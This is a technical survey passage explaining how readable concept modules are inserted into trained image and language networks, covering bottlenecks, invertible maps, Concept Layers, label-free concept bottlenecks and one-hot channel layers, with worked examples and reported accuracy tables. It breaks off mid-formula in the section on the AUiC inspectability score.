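# Inserting Interpretable Modules into Trained Neural Networks

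## How a readable module fits inside a trained network

A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of unlabeled numbers to the next. To make part of this computation readable, researchers can insert a small block, called the inserted module, between two layers of a trained network, called the host network. Some of the module's numbers are each labeled with a concept, which is a property that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "politics". The later layers then continue from the module's output. For any input, a person can read the labeled numbers, and can also change one of them to see how the answer changes.

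The idea took shape in computer vision between 2018 and 2020. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) replaced each image with a generated caption and a short list of questions and answers about the picture, and the later stages used only this text. Performance was 5% lower on labeling and 10% higher on image retrieval than with ordinary image features. That pipeline was purpose-built, whereas *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) inserted a layer of named parts and materials into an existing network, PSPNet, which assigns every pixel of a street photograph to a class such as road or building. In April 2020, *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced a module that also runs backwards and leaves the host network's weights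 unchanged. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) followed that July, with networks that predict named concepts first and the answer second. Work on language models came later. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) inserted a module into a small model that turns sentences into vectors.

The practice still has no single name. Bucher's and Losch's groups used the term "semantic bottleneck", as did Marcos (2020) in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*. Other names are "concept layer" and "interpretation network". Some people would say "adapter", although in most machine-learning writing that word covers any small trainable block in a frozen network, readable or not.

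### Why single units rarely mean one thing

A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input, and each position in the vector is a unit, or neuron. Image networks run the same detectors at every point of the picture, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) treats a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the picture and a third for the detector, or channel.

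People need a module to read a layer because many of its units do not stand for a single concept, though some come close. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) makes this point about earlier attempts to match channels with visual concepts. The usual explanation is distributed coding, in which many units together represent one concept and each unit helps represent several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986.

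Suppose a layer with two units encodes "wheel" as the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "fur" as (0.8, −0.6). A picture that contains both gives the sum, (1.4, 0.2). Each concept changes both units, so neither unit represents a single concept. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a weighted sum of the units recovers each concept exactly. The wheel score is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, and the fur score is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.

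Suppose the network also encodes "water", as (0, 1). Two dimensions have no room for a third perpendicular direction, so the water direction overlaps with the others. A picture of water alone has the activation (0, 1), and the wheel formula gives it a score of 0.8 even though the picture contains no wheel. Encoding more concepts than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the directions can be nearly perpendicular, which makes the false scores much smaller but not zero.

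Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that units with several meanings also appear in networks that have enough units for every feature, so finding such units does not prove superposition. They also note that some concepts do not lie along a single direction, which is a problem for any module that looks for one.

Researchers also haven't settled why training produces such codes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) cites an observation that single-meaning units tend to take on more meanings as training proceeds, perhaps because this stores information more efficiently. Esser and colleagues argue that distributed coding helps a network handle noisy inputs and variation within a class, and that networks built to keep concepts apart typically perform worse. If they are right, it makes sense to let the host train freely and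 translate its activations afterwards.

### Cutting the host

Call the host f. A cut splits it into a prefix g, which holds the layers before the cut, and a suffix h, which holds the layers after it. For an input x,

f(x) = h(g(x)), or f = h∘g.

The prefix produces the activation a = g(x), a vector of d numbers. With a module T in the gap, the network becomes

h∘T∘g, which computes h(T(g(x))).

T receives a and must return something the suffix can accept, normally another vector of d numbers. In most modules, a reading step r turns a into n readable numbers, c = r(a), and a writing step w turns c back into d numbers. Losch and colleagues describe a variant that omits the writing step and replaces the first layer of the suffix with one that takes the shorter vector c directly.

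Where a module is inserted affects how much translation it has to do. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, no operation between layers singles out individual units, so a concept can be represented by any weighted combination of units. Inside the blocks that transform each position separately, the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit on its own, which makes single units more likely to be meaningful.

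T should also be differentiable, so that one can compute its derivatives, the rates at which its output changes as its input changes. Training uses these rates to trace an error at the output back to the weights that contributed to it. If T had no usable derivatives, training on errors in the final answer could adjust the suffix but not the reading step or the prefix. Losch's group did not need this because it trained the reading step separately on labeled examples and then retrained only the layers after it. Esser and colleagues need the derivatives because their training objective contains the determinant of the module's matrix of derivatives. After training, the derivatives also give a quick estimate of how much the answer would change if one readable number changed slightly.

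That estimate holds only for small changes. Measuring the effect of a larger change requires an intervention, which means keeping the input fixed, replacing c with an altered version c*, and comparing h(w(c*)) with h(w(c)). Losch's group altered c by setting the positive scores of chosen concepts to zero. Bidusa and Markovitch give the example of a credit-approval model in which a user lowers the "Politics" score so that an applicant's politics counts less in the decision. Esser and colleagues replaced one part of an image's representation with the same part from another image, for example to change a digit's color but keep its shape.

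### Three routes for the signal

**Through a bottleneck.** Everything the suffix receives must pass through the readable numbers, so T(a) = w(r(a)). The earlier picture with a wheel and fur has activation (1.4, 0.2). A module whose only concept is "wheel" reads a score of 1 and writes back (0.6, 0.8). This drops the fur component, (0.8, −0.6), which is the residual, the part of an activation that the readable dimensions do not account for.

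In full-size networks, the residual can be large. Bidusa and Markovitch project activations of 384 numbers linearly onto 100 concept scores, which discards at least 284 independent directions. Losch's group replaced 4,096 channels with 70 at one of the places they tried. Both groups then retrained the suffix to make up for the loss. In return, a person knows that the suffix gets all its information about the input from the concept scores. But Marcos objects that a highly nonlinear decoder follows the bottleneck in the street-scene network, which makes it hard to study how the concepts lead to the answer.

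**Through an invertible map.** An invertible map φ turns the d numbers into d other numbers, and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers the originals exactly. The module is T(a) = φ⁻¹(φ(a)), which equals a unless someone edits the new numbers between the two steps, so the host's answers stay the same without retraining. In the two-unit example with only wheels and fur, φ turns (1.4, 0.2) into the scores (1, 1). Setting the fur score to zero gives (1, 0), and φ⁻¹ turns that into (0.6, 0.8), which goes on to the suffix.

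This route keeps all the information but gives up a short, complete readout. Because φ cannot discard anything, Esser and colleagues reserve a residual factor for whatever the named concepts miss. A concept may also take up a block of numbers. For images of colored digits, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Of the 64 numbers in its activation, their method allotted 12 to the digit and 19 to the color, leaving 33 for the residual.

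**Along the original path, with a readable addition.** The network keeps the original activation and adds the module's output to it: T(a) = a + w(r(a)). This suits transformers well because, as Barez and colleagues explain, each transformer block already reads from a running sum and adds its output to it. This sum is called the "residual stream", which is unrelated to the residual described above. An inserted module of this type adds one more term to the sum.

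This arrangement gives people less control over the network. Suppose the module detects "wheel" in (1.4, 0.2) and adds half of the wheel direction, so that the suffix receives (1.7, 0.6). If a person sets the module's wheel score to zero, the suffix receives the original (1.4, 0.2), which still contains the wheel information. The readable numbers describe what the module adds, but they don't limit what else the suffix uses from the original activation.

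A module is semi-transparent when some of its dimensions have a stated meaning and the rest of the signal passes through unexplained. Readable additions and invertible maps with a residual factor are both semi-transparent. A strict bottleneck is designed to avoid this, and does so as long as its scores carry no information beyond their stated meanings.

### What a readable score can be evidence for

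Suppose the module gives "wheel" a high score and the network answers "car". An observer might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs a different test: that information about wheels is present at that layer, that the network uses it to reach its answer, or that this score means "wheel" and nothing else.

Presence is the easiest to check, either by comparing the scores with labels on new examples or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations and has no effect on the output. Success shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the network recovers it. Suppose the suffix after the two-unit layer computes only the fur score, 0.8 times the first unit minus 0.6 times the second. A probe would detect wheels perfectly, yet adding any amount of the wheel direction would leave the output unchanged, because the change is a multiple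 of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8, which is zero.

Testing whether the network uses the module's features therefore requires an intervention. Räuker and colleagues explain why for a single unit: if it robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make the network worse at recognizing dogs. Losch's group ran a similar test on the full validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and measured the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 100 is a perfect match. With the module after the network's fourth block, removing the positive evidence for building parts cut the overlap for buildings from 91.4 to 0.0, while the overlap for cars fell only from 93.9 to 93.2. This is strong evidence that the network uses those features, at least in the version with the retrained suffix. When the module came after a later stage that pools information across the picture, the overlap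 for buildings was still 25.5, so the suffix could identify some of them from the remaining information.

An intervention can also mislead by producing an activation unlike any the suffix received in training, because the answer may then break down for reasons unrelated to the concept. Esser and colleagues show a mild form of this problem with their autoencoder. When they blended two images by moving in a straight line between the original activations, the decoded pictures had ghostly double outlines. The pictures looked natural when they instead blended the translated versions the same way and mapped the result back.

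The hardest claim to support is that a dimension has a single meaning, because this requires testing two things. A dimension that means "wheel" must change when wheels appear or disappear, and stay the same when anything else changes. Esser and colleagues train their map to meet both requirements, using pairs of images that share one concept and differ in the rest. Losch and colleagues test a finished module by measuring how well the area where a channel responds matches the area that people marked with the concept.

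In the street-scene interventions, removing the building parts also cut the overlap for the separate class "wall" from 51.4 to 2.8. Losch and colleagues (2021) list a part named "wall" under "building", which may account for much of that drop. A more troubling result is that removing the bicycle parts cut the overlap for motorbikes from 63.2 to 11.6, while removing the motorbike parts lowered the overlap for bicycles only from 74.1 to 72.0. The network evidently relied on channels labeled as bicycle parts to recognize motorbikes, which is a reason to doubt that "bicycle" is the right label for them.

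Even a channel that responds to only one sort of thing may be more specific than its label. For example, GoogLeNet, the image classifier examined in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, has several floppy-ear detectors that appear to respond to different levels of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings.

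## Projecting activations onto a list of named concepts

To label a dimension with a concept, researchers need a direction in the host's activation space that represents that concept. Losch's group learned its directions from labeled examples, which take a lot of work to collect. Bidusa and Markovitch avoid labeling in their module, the Concept Layer. Their host takes text as input, so they can run a concept's name through the prefix and use the resulting activation as the concept's direction.

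### Building a Concept Layer

The builder starts with n concepts and a text for each, which may be the concept's name, a definition or a set of related documents. The prefix turns the text for concept i into an activation, and dividing this vector by its length gives a concept vector vᵢ of length 1. The n concept vectors form the rows of an n × d matrix M.

For an input with activation a, the reading step computes the scores c = Ma. Each score is the dot product of a with one concept vector, which equals the cosine of the angle between them times the length of a. For display, Bidusa and Markovitch divide the scores by this length, which gives cosine similarities that a person can sort to find the concepts closest to the input.

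The writing step uses the pseudo-inverse of M, written M†, which turns scores back into an activation. With fewer concepts than dimensions, many different activations have the same scores, and M† picks the shortest of them. The suffix therefore receives

T(a) = M†Ma.

This is the part of the activation a that can be written as a sum of multiples of the concept vectors. The module drops the rest, called the residual. M and M† stay fixed once computed, so the module has no weights to train.

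Suppose the host has three-dimensional activations and the list has two concepts, "trade" with the vector (1, 0, 0) and "economy" with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). An input has the activation (2, 1, 2). Its trade score is 2, and its economy score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation has length 3, so a person would see a similarity of 0.67 for both. To write the scores back, M† combines 1.25 of each concept vector, which gives (2, 1, 0). This recovers the first two coordinates but loses the third, because neither concept vector has a third component. An input with the activation (2, 1, −5) would also reach the suffix as (2, 1, 0).

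Bidusa and Markovitch call the retraining of the suffix "welding". They train the suffix until the vectors at each of its layers are close to those at the same layers of the original host. The prefix has to stay frozen during welding because it produced the concept vectors. If it changed, the rows of M would no longer match what it produces for those concepts. A second Concept Layer has to go deeper in the network than the first, because welding it at an earlier point would retrain layers that the first one depends on.

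### Editing one of two overlapping concepts

In the example, the two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so even an input purely about trade, such as (2, 0, 0), has an economy score of 1.2. Suppose a person tries to make the suffix ignore the economy by setting that score to 0 and leaving the trade score at 2. M† then returns (2, −1.5, 0).

The second coordinate holds the only part of "economy" that "trade" does not share. Removing "economy" should have changed this coordinate from 1 to 0, but the edit changed it to −1.5, so the suffix now receives a vector that points away from the economy. To get (2, 0, 0), the person would have had to lower the economy score from 2 to 1.2, which requires knowing how much the two vectors overlap.

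The overshoot grows with the overlap between concept vectors. If two concept vectors have cosine ρ, changing one score by 1 while holding the other fixed moves the activation by 1/√(1 − ρ²). This distance is 1.25 in the example and about 3.2 when ρ is 0.95. Bidusa and Markovitch acknowledge that correlated concepts can make M ill-conditioned, so small changes in the scores can cause large changes in the reconstruction.

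*Concept Bottleneck Models* had already pointed out that a formula can detect a concept well without showing how to alter the activation so that only that concept changes. M† gives the smallest change that moves the chosen score and leaves the other listed scores unchanged. In the example this is the wrong change, because an input that really had less to do with the economy would probably have a lower trade score too.

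### Searching Wikipedia for concepts

Bidusa and Markovitch also automate the choice of concepts, taking 100 from the category graph of English Wikipedia, in which broad categories link to narrower ones. The idea builds on *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022), which used an ontology to translate a model's output vectors into concept scores for people to read but did not feed the scores back into a network.

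The search looks for categories that distinguish texts from one another. For each category, it scores every text in a sample and computes the variance of the scores. A narrower category is eligible if its variance exceeds its parent's by more than a threshold. Suppose "Sports" has a variance of 0.010 and the threshold is 0.002. "Sports venues" at 0.014 and "Sports festivals" at 0.013 are eligible, with gains of 0.004 and 0.003, but "Chess patrons" at 0.011 is not. The priority of "Sports" is the average gain of its eligible children, 0.0035.

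At each step, the algorithm takes the category with the highest priority, adds all its eligible children to the list, and computes their priorities. If it runs out of candidates before reaching 100 concepts, it lowers the threshold and starts again from everything on the list. The threshold can fall below zero, which lets in categories with less variance than their parents.

Sampling texts from one task gives a task-specific list, while general text gives a task-agnostic one. For restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the search chose sensible categories such as "Pubs" and "Cuisine", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai". For news stories, it chose both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", and both "Sport by decade" and "Sports by decade". Such duplicates can enter because the algorithm compares each category only with its parent. The prefix presumably gives the categories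 in each pair almost identical vectors, and editing one score overshoots most when vectors are that similar.

### Accuracy before and after

The host in the experiments was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a sentence encoder with six layers and activations of 384 numbers. Bidusa and Markovitch inserted a Concept Layer between the fifth and sixth layers, and in some versions a second between the fourth and fifth. Welding took 15 passes through the training text, each lasting 22 to 30 minutes on a single GPU. For each of three tasks, they then trained a new classifier on the output of each version and another on the output of the original host. The tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), telling positive reviews from negative ones (Yelp Polarity), and assigning encyclopedia entries to categories (DBpedia).

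| Accuracy (%) | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original host | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| One layer, task-agnostic concepts | 91.78 | 90.44 | 98.39 |
| Two layers, task-agnostic concepts | 91.75 | 90.54 | 98.32 |
| One layer, task-specific concepts | 91.86 | 90.84 | 98.32 |
| Two layers, task-specific concepts | 91.78 | 91.11 | 98.32 |

Every version's accuracy stayed within 0.34 points of the original's. The small gains in most cells mean little because the table gives one figure per version and no spread across training runs. The test is also easy, since telling four news topics apart, or good reviews from bad, takes only a few independent directions, and 100 concepts can provide more than enough. The new classifiers also helped. With the original host's classifier, accuracy on Yelp fell by up to 3.1 points, though the modified models with new classifiers still agreed with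 the original on 93% to 99% of inputs.

There is much less evidence that a person can usefully edit the scores. Bidusa and Markovitch took a version built for Yelp and scaled down its "Economy" score, as a user who wants recommendations regardless of price might do. They present a three-row table of excerpts from reviews whose classification then changed from negative to positive. Each row pairs a favorable or neutral remark with a complaint about price, such as praise for a Caesar salad next to annoyance at the cost of a margarita.

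They call this a short proof of concept, and they do not report how many reviews changed, how many of those had nothing to do with price, or whether scaling down an unrelated concept would have changed the same reviews. The Yelp list also contains "Trade", so the edit may have overshot as in the worked example. The credit-approval model with a "Politics" score is hypothetical.

### Replacing the suffix with a linear head

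Marcos's objection to the street-scene network, that opaque layers follow the readable ones, also applies to a Concept Layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) had already avoided this problem for image classifiers in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They kept the prefix, which here was almost the whole network, and replaced everything after it with a linear classifier whose only inputs are concept scores. The classifier computes a weighted sum, which is simple enough for a person to follow from concepts to answer.

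They obtained concept directions in two ways. The first uses examples. For a concept such as "stripes", they collected 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without, and trained a linear classifier to separate the host's activations for the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The images need not come from the host's training data, so a builder can use a labeled dataset from elsewhere. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists simpler options, such as the difference between the two groups' average activations.

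The second way gets concept vectors from words, using CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that give similar vectors to a picture and a fitting caption. If the host is CLIP's image network, the text network's vector for "stripes" can serve directly as the concept vector. To get a list of words, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers."

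A concept's score is the dot product of the activation with the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length. The new linear head rates each class by a weighted sum of these scores. Training penalizes nonzero weights so that each class depends on few concepts. For the class "rose", the largest weights went to "flower", "thorns" and "red".

Accuracy falls when the list of concepts doesn't capture enough of what the task requires. For such cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version that adds a residual predictor, a second linear classifier that works on the full activation. They train it after fixing the concept head, and the network sums the outputs of the two. The figures below are for concepts learned from examples. The two skin-lesion rows give the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one.

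| Dataset | Original | Concept head only | With residual predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects (accuracy) | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100, finer classes (accuracy) | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, objects in scenes (average precision) | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB, bird species (accuracy) | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (ranking) | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (ranking) | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

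On HAM10000, a concept head with eight concepts that dermatologists use scored within 1.6 points of the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the concept head also matches the original model on ISIC, but it trails by 8.5 points there. On CIFAR-100, taking concepts from text narrowed the gap by raising accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, but the list also grew from 170 concepts to 527.

### What the residual predictor does to the explanation

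The hybrid nearly recovers the original accuracy, and simple algebra explains why. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the concept head takes a weighted sum of those scores. Adding a linear predictor on the full activation gives another weighted sum of the same numbers:

w·(Ca) + u·a = (Cᵀw + u)·a,

where C is the matrix of concept vectors, scaled as above, w holds the head's weights for one class, and u holds the residual predictor's. An ordinary linear classifier on the activation has the same form. For the CIFAR datasets, the "original" in the table is just such a classifier on top of CLIP, so the hybrid could in principle match it with any list of concepts at all. Nor does anything confine the residual predictor to what the concepts miss. In the three-dimensional example, it could use the lost third coordinate, but it could also use the first two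 and overrule the trade and economy scores.

Training the concept head first is meant to prevent this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that the residual predictor mostly changed an answer when the concept head had low confidence in it, which is reassuring for confident answers. But the residual predictor raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, so for at least 16% of the test images the correct answer depends on a part of the model that nobody can interpret. They accept that the residual predictor may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* likewise describes the extra path as a trade-off that preserves performance but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

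Editing experiments measure part of this drawback. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on photographs with a misleading pattern, for example one in which every table appears with a dog, and tested them on photographs without it. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Across ten such cases, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual predictor, and from 65.7% to 71.3% with it. The second gain was smaller, probably because the residual predictor could still use information about the dog. Retraining on photographs without the misleading pattern brought both versions to about 86%.

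They also asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to do the editing without knowing what the misleading pattern was. In each of nine cases, a volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and chose which to delete. This took about 34 seconds per case and raised average accuracy on that class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random from those ten lowered it to 60.4%. This comparison makes the study much stronger evidence than the Yelp reviews, because it shows that the choice of concepts mattered and that people could choose well from the names. In this study, the hybrid gained almost as much, 9.4 points compared with 9.9. But both experiments edited weights in a newly trained head, so they don't show how the original classifier used those concepts.

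### Lists of concepts without labeled examples

Concept vectors made from text require CLIP as the host, because a concept vector is useful only in the activation space it comes from. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by using CLIP to supervise a different host, without human labels for the concepts.

They first asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that help to recognize each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name or to each other, and concepts that CLIP barely detected in the training images. The second filter stops the model from explaining a prediction of "lemon" with a concept that means almost the same thing.

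Oikarinen and colleagues then learn a direction in the host for each remaining concept. CLIP scores how well each training image matches the concept's phrase, and training adjusts the direction until the host's scores follow the same pattern across the images. They compare the two sets of scores by standardizing them, cubing every entry and taking the cosine. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 and leaves a 1 at 1, so the comparison depends mostly on the images in which the concept is strongest. They discard any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, then train a linear head with about 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

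This was the first concept bottleneck on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. It reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the original ResNet-50 network. An equally sparse head that used the host's unnamed features reached 74.4%, so sparsity accounts for a little under half of the loss. On CIFAR-100, the concept model did better than the sparse head on unnamed features, scoring 65.1% against 58.3%.

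The ImageNet model uses 4,505 concepts, whereas ResNet-50 produces only 2,048 numbers at that layer. The list of scores is therefore longer than the activation and can in principle preserve all its information. The term "bottleneck" is misleading here because the scores do not restrict what reaches the head. Explanations are short only because the head has few nonzero weights. Such a long list also allows leakage, where a score carries information beyond what its concept's name describes.

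Oikarinen and colleagues show that people can repair such a model by hand, without retraining it. One image of a strainer had a high score for "a hat", and the model misclassified it as a poke bonnet. Setting that score to zero corrected the answer. They also changed ten weights in the head, in five pairs, which fixed 38 answers on the validation images and broke 17. Overall accuracy rose only from 71.98% to 72.02%.

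The labels can be no better than CLIP's representation of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues expect their method to do worse in specialized fields such as medicine, and recommend using human labels there when they exist. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead replaced CLIP with CXR-CLIP, a version trained on medical images, and used it both to filter candidate concepts from GPT-4o and to label the X-rays.

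Other successors change what the scores cover or how the builder obtains them. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one design that scores concepts for both the whole image and patches of it, and another that also predicts where in the image each concept appears. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) avoid using CLIP and derive the linear head without supervised training. They applied their method to more than 40 frozen image classifiers and report better results than CLIP-based models with supervised heads.

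### Starting from the activations

A list of concepts written by a language model may include properties that no photograph shows, such as the taste of a food, or that the host network does not encode. The newest methods therefore find directions in the activations first and then name them.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. The autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. For every entry, one language model describes the images that activate it most, and another condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates how visible and relevant they are. An algorithm then adds concepts to a list one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. A near-duplicate of a listed concept would barely improve the reconstruction,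 so this rule guards against the repetition in the Wikipedia lists.

The final model resembles a Concept Layer. It approximates each image vector as a weighted sum of the text vectors of a few concepts, discards the residual, and applies a linear classifier to the approximation. Gong and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones on the same host, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
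|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the full activation | 88.80 | 70.10 | 72.14 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 84.50 | 56.00 | 63.63 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 86.40 | 65.13 | 62.40 |
| Gong and colleagues | 88.61 | 70.03 | 72.01 |

With a larger version of CLIP and 11 datasets, their average accuracy was 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full activation. A concept bottleneck therefore loses almost no accuracy on image classification. But this is weak evidence that the concept names are right. If a sum of concept vectors lies very close to the original image vector, a linear classifier will treat the two almost alike, whatever the concepts are called. In the explanations that Gong and colleagues chose to print, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is a leading concept for both a cock and a Tibetan terrier. The terrier's explanation also includes "a dark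 brown creature with black and white stripes".

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to produce shorter lists. It also starts with a sparse autoencoder, but selects concepts from the autoencoder's dictionary using a "teacher", usually a small uninterpretable classifier trained on the same frozen host. In each round, the method takes the inputs on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst. It finds the parts of these inputs that are important for the teacher's output but not yet for the concept model's, and adds the concept that best explains the remaining error. It names concepts after this selection, so only the chosen ones need names.

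The method works for text as well as images. On AG News, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier that used 31,477 dictionary entries. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify each sentence's role in a medical abstract, 100 concepts gave 76.0%, which matched the teacher. Accuracy depends heavily on the teacher's quality. With a weak teacher that took its answers from a language model's next-word predictions, it fell to 43.8% on PubMed-20k, while a linear classifier on the active dictionary entries reached 70.9%.

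Stammer and colleagues state that they select concepts for agreement with the teacher, not correctness, so a teacher that relies on a misleading shortcut will pass it on. They also tested the text concepts by having one language model describe each concept from the documents that activate it most, and another predict its scores on new documents from the description alone. With the stronger teachers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k. The descriptions therefore capture part of what the scores track. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check every name, which is practical for a list of a hundred.

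## Narrow layers trained to hold one concept per channel

The vectors in a concept projection can overlap, so editing one score may require adjusting others. Losch's group aimed instead for a narrow layer in which each channel responds to a single concept. They built two versions. One learns its concepts from labeled pictures, and the other finds its own by making channels compete to be active. A later method for language models also forces a discrete choice, but among thousands of learned vectors.

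### Seventy channels with labels

The host is again PSPNet, the street-scene network, with the 19 classes of Cityscapes. From the 377 parts and materials marked in Broden+, a collection of annotated photographs, Losch and colleagues kept 70 that seemed relevant to streets. These were 59 parts, such as a car's wheel or a building's roof, and 11 materials, such as brick and skin. They left out whole objects because a "car" channel would only move the task of recognizing cars to an earlier layer.

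Each new channel computes a weighted sum of the host's channels at one position in the picture, plus a constant. The layer uses the same weights at every position, which makes it a 1×1 convolution. At a position with activation a, its output is

c = Wa + b,

where W has one row for each concept. The reading step thus has nearly the same form as in a Concept Layer, except that the rows come from training on labeled pixels.

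Training has two phases. In the first, Losch and colleagues train only W and b on Broden+. One pixel can show both a wheel and rubber, so parts and materials form separate groups. Within each group, softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and training raises the share of the correct concept. In the second phase, they freeze the new layer, replace the first layer of the suffix with one that accepts 70 channels, and retrain the suffix on Cityscapes.

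Freezing the layer protects its labels, because retraining can change what a channel detects. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that responded to dogs in a network trained to recognize objects, then to waterfalls after the network was retrained on scenes.

The suffix receives the raw scores, not the shares. When Losch and colleagues passed on the shares instead, the segmentation score of one version fell from 74.7 to 43.0. This score is the overlap measure from the earlier interventions, averaged over the 19 classes. Softmax pushes all the weaker scores in a group toward zero, so the drop suggests that the suffix used them. A "wheel" score may therefore affect the output even at locations without a wheel.

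Segmentation improves as the list of concepts grows, and the choice of concepts matters less. With the layer near the end of the network, Losch and colleagues got a segmentation score of 26.0 with six concepts, 65.1 with 36, 72.8 with 70 and 76.4 with all 377. They compared relevant concepts with irrelevant ones from the rest of Broden+, which includes furniture and household appliances. The relevant concepts gave better accuracy in short lists, but the difference was negligible with 86 concepts. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the suffix relies on the named concepts, as with concept projections.

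### One active channel at each position

The second version needs no labels. It is also a 1×1 convolution, but softmax is now part of the layer, and its output goes to the suffix. If the convolution produces the scores x₁, …, x_K, channel k outputs

exp(x_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T),

where T is a number called the temperature. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the shares 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first share is above 0.9999 and the others are almost zero.

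Losch and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 while training the layer together with the suffix. With t for the current step and τ for the last step of the schedule, the rule is

T = 0.01 + 0.99 (1 − t/τ)¹⁰,

so T has already fallen to about 0.011 halfway through. The published formula has 1 as its first term, which must be a misprint because T would then never drop below 1. After training, they replace softmax with a hard choice that outputs 1 for the channel with the highest score and 0 for the rest.

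The layer could not learn if it made a hard choice from the start. A slight change in one score usually leaves the winner the same, so the derivative is zero and gives no information about how to improve the weights. At a temperature of 1, the derivatives are large enough to be useful. In the example, the derivative of the first share with respect to its score is 0.22. At a temperature of 0.1 it is below 0.0005, so the layer has to do most of its learning while its outputs are still soft.

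Losch's group also tried keeping the temperature at 1 and adding a penalty for spreading activity over several channels. They then measured how much accuracy each method lost after the switch to a hard choice. For a layer with two blocks of 50 channels, the score dropped from 75.8 to 75.5 with the falling temperature, but from 76.0 to 25.8 with the penalty. In the penalized network, the weaker channels still carried much of the information that the suffix used, so anyone looking only at the strongest channel would have missed it.

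Only a layer with a single block has exactly one active channel at each position. Losch and colleagues often place several blocks side by side, each with its own active channel. Two blocks of ten channels can produce 10 × 10 = 100 combinations at a position, twice as many as one block of 50. But a channel's effect on the suffix can then depend on which channel is active in the other block, which brings back a small amount of distributed coding.

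### Scoring how well channels match concepts

Losch and colleagues devised the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC) to compare such layers. It uses pictures in which people have marked where each concept appears.

Let M be the set of pixels where a channel exceeds some threshold, and L the set that people marked with a concept. The usual measure of overlap, the intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. This is hard on small concepts, for which a few stray pixels make a large difference. Losch and colleagues therefore average it with the same ratio for the pixels outside each set, written M′ and L′:

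mIoU = ½ ( |M∩L| / |M∪L| + |M′∩L′| / |M′∪L′| ).

They add up the pixel counts over all pictures before dividing. For each channel-concept pair, they use the threshold that gives the highest mIoU, then label the channel with its best-matching concept. Segmentation researchers also use "mIoU" for a score that averages over classes instead.

The next step is to find the fraction of channels whose best mIoU is at least ξ, for every ξ from 0.5 to 1. The AUiC is twice the area under this curve. For K channels,

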